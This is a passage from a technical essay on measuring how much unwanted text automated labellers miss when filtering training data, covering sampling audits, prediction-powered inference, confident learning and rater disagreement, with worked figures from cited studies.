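The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the corpus, and Yue and Vance show that it can mislead when they aren't. In Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in a comment thread, because deeper replies address someone more often, but in human labels it falls slightly. When Yue and Vance corrected Haiku's labels with its average error rates, the false rise more than doubled, to 2.02 points. The correction divides any difference between groups by recall minus w, which is about 0.65 − 0.19 for Haiku, so it enlarges differences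 caused by bias as much as real ones.

### Reading what the labeller passed

The direct way to find missed text is to read a random sample of what the labeller passed. In the running example, about one passed document in a thousand is unwanted, assuming all documents are the same length. There is therefore about a 36% chance (0.99897¹⁰⁰⁰) that a random sample of 1,000 passed documents contains no unwanted ones.

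A clean sample sets an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean documents in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A developer who reads 3,000 documents and finds nothing can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, whether the corpus has one trillion tokens or a hundred trillion. Reading 3,000 documents of the average length of the K2 Team's web documents would take about 130 hours at 250 words a minute, which is feasible for almost any developer.

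More precise figures need larger samples. Finding about ten missed documents would mean reading around 10,000, and ten would put the rate between 0.05% and 0.18%. The readers also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly flag 1% of acceptable documents, they will flag about ten acceptable documents for every one that was really missed, so someone has to recheck each document they flag.

Random sampling has the great advantage that nobody has to guess what the blind spot is, but it finds rare kinds of text only by luck. If one kind makes up 0.01% of the passed documents, a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including at least one such document, and a single odd document may not look like part of a pattern.

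Stratified sampling can find more errors for the same amount of reading. Developers divide the passed documents into groups, sample some groups more heavily, and weight each group's error rate by its share of the total. Suppose the 5% of documents with scores just below the threshold contain 80% of the misses. A thousand documents from that group would include about 16 unwanted ones, compared with one in an ordinary random sample of the same size. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* used this method for its human grading. It took 30% of the continuations from the upper half of Perspective's scale, where text from detoxified models seldom scores, and corrected the averages for this.

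Grouping documents by the labeller's score makes blind spots harder to find, though. Text that the labeller confidently and wrongly passes has a low score, so it falls in the large group that developers sample lightly. If they read 500 documents from each group instead of 1,000 at random, they read about half as many from the large group. Each document read from that group also represents many others, so finding one unwanted document among those 500 would add 0.19 percentage points to the estimate, when the true total is about 0.1%. It makes sense to group documents by source, format or length as well, since these may separate out kinds of text that the score does not.

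Yue and Vance's auditing method, Threadsafe, picks the comments that most affect the statistic and are hardest to predict, then corrects for each comment's chance of selection. With 1,000 human labels, it could rule out the rise in toxicity that appeared in Haiku's labels.

### Adding human labels to machine labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small human-labelled sample with machine labels for everything else. Count an "unwanted" label as 1 and an "acceptable" label as 0. Then

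prevalence = average machine label in the corpus − average of (machine label − human label) in the sample

In the running example, the first average is 2.88%. In a random sample of 10,000 documents, the labeller would wrongly flag about 198 and miss about 10, so the second average is 188 ÷ 10,000, or 1.88%, and the estimate is 1%. With n documents in the sample and N in the rest of the corpus, the 95% margin of error is

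1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the machine labels ÷ N)

The method makes no assumption about the labeller's errors, which can depend on dialect, length or anything else, as long as the sample comes from the same population as the corpus. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method separately and found that its intervals were valid, while treating the predictions as true gave invalid ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the method also has a smaller variance in large samples than Rogan and Gladen's correction when both use the same human labels.

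Even so, it can be worse than ignoring the labeller. The variance of the differences is small only if the labeller is usually right about the rare cases, and two-thirds of this labeller's flags are wrong. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by tuning how much the estimate relies on the machine labels:

prevalence = average human label in the sample + λ × (average machine label in the corpus − average machine label in the sample)

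Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For the invented labeller, the best value is about 0.31. With 10,000 human labels, the estimates all centre on 1%, with these margins:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±0.32 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.28 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.20 |
| PPI++ | ±0.17 |

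PPI++ is as precise here as about 13,800 human labels used alone, a useful but modest gain. The margins of error also rely on an approximation that can fail when a few rare items determine the result. In Yue and Vance's simulated audits of comment threads, 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value as little as 55% of the time for some statistics.

Because people label a random sample, the estimated total accounts for blind spots nobody has thought of, provided that the raters recognise the text as unwanted. The estimate doesn't show what a blind spot is, but someone might find out by reading the ten or so missed documents together and noticing, for example, that eight are threats worded as friendly advice.

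### Looking for labels that the data contradict

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues described in 2021, is a way to look for label errors without new human labels. The developers split the labelled data into, say, four parts and train a model on three of them to predict the labels in the fourth. They repeat this until every item has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. Then, for each class, they average the probability the models gave that class across the items labelled with it. If the average for "unwanted" is 80%, a page labelled "acceptable" with an 85% probability of being "unwanted" is probably mislabelled.

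Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, used this method to remove suspect items from three Russian collections and retrained a classifier on what was left:

| Collection | Training items | Removed | Change in F1 | Compared with removing as many at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | 3.75% | −0.0033 | −0.0005 |
| Acceptable grammar | 8,524 | 18.4% | −0.0373 | +0.0166 |
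| Logical entailment | 2,337 | 35.5% | +0.0134 | +0.1348 |

Removing the items with suspect labels improved results only on the smallest collection, whose test set has about 290 items, so the gain comes to roughly four answers. On the other two, the classifier did better with those items left in. In the smaller collections, the method did choose items better than chance, since removing items at random gave worse results. In the grammar collection, however, 82% of the removed items came from the rarer class, "unacceptable". Some of those labels were presumably wrong, but a method that mistakes rare examples for errors would be a poor way to clean a corpus in which unwanted text is rare.

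The method also can't find a complete blind spot, because the models learn to predict the teacher's wrong labels, which then look right. It is more useful for isolated mistakes, like the Christmas worksheets that Qwen scored as illegal activity.

### People disagree about the standard

All these checks, except confident learning, treat human labels as the truth. A common measure of whether people agree is Cohen's kappa:

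kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two people who checked 80 of the food-ordering conversations agreed on 90% of them, but most conversations had no defect, so they would have agreed on 74% by chance. Their kappa was 0.61. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had found a real defect that the other had missed. Even careful readers miss defects, so human review gives a minimum for the number of errors.

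Agreement about toxicity is lower. The raters in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* had a Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, of 0.48. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in what the raters know, such as whether they are familiar with African-American English. Sap and colleagues' 2019 study introduced instructions that draw attention to race and dialect to reduce mistakes of this kind. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* left such instructions out, on the grounds that a language model has no group identity and shouldn't use slurs that a group has reclaimed. The same sentence can therefore be acceptable from a person but unwanted from a model, so raters need to know whether they are judging it as a person's or a model's.

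Context can matter even more. In a set of replies to news comments, raters who could read the comment above called 1.2% of the replies toxic, while raters who saw only the replies called 7.2% toxic. A labeller that agreed perfectly with one group would look badly wrong to the other. The wording of the question has a similar effect on language models. When Yue and Vance asked Haiku about Reddit comments, it flagged 14.8% as hate speech and 47.6% as toxic.

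In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested whether human labels improve a classifier. Six university students relabelled 1,275 prompts that a group of safety classifiers was unsure about. They disagreed with the original labels on 27.5% of the prompts, in both directions. Ferrao and colleagues then trained the same classifier on each set of labels. Its mean F1 on held-out tests was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and their descriptions of what each user wanted.

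An improvement of 0.011 is small given that more than a quarter of the labels changed, and chance could explain it. The students' own kappa on these difficult prompts was only 0.55, so the new labels were also far from certain. The benefit may be larger on ordinary text, because the right answer is clearer, or smaller, because the labels need less correcting.

### One label or a range of opinion

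Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the combined human labels are a better guide than the original ones, even though people disagree about individual prompts. The news comments also provide evidence that combining raters removes noise. A reply to a toxic comment was 1.63 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when each label came from one rater, and 2.39 times as likely when it came from the majority of all the raters. Random mistakes weaken such a pattern, and a majority vote removes many of them. A developer also has to decide whether to keep each page, and a majority verdict is easy to explain and to test against.

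The case for keeping the disagreement is that a majority label treats a page that 40% of people object to the same as a page nobody objects to. If one group of readers consistently finds something threatening and the rest do not, the minority's judgement isn't random noise, and collecting more votes will only make the majority's label more certain. Ferrao and colleagues collected labels on a four-point scale but reduced them to two classes for training, which they list as a limitation.

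Labelling texts with the share of raters who object is practical. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* trained one of its classifiers on the fraction of annotators who called each comment toxic. A labeller trained this way estimates what share of people would object to a text, so developers can set an explicit threshold, such as removing anything to which at least a fifth of people would object. With only four raters, as most of the news comments had, the share for a single text is a very rough estimate, but a labeller can average over many similar texts.

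The share of raters who objected still doesn't show who they were. An objection rate of 20% could mean that one person in five objects in every group, or that everyone objects in a group that makes up a fifth of the raters and no one else does. In the second case, a majority label would ignore that group's judgement. Developers can tell the two cases apart only if they record which group each rater belongs to and recruit enough raters from each.
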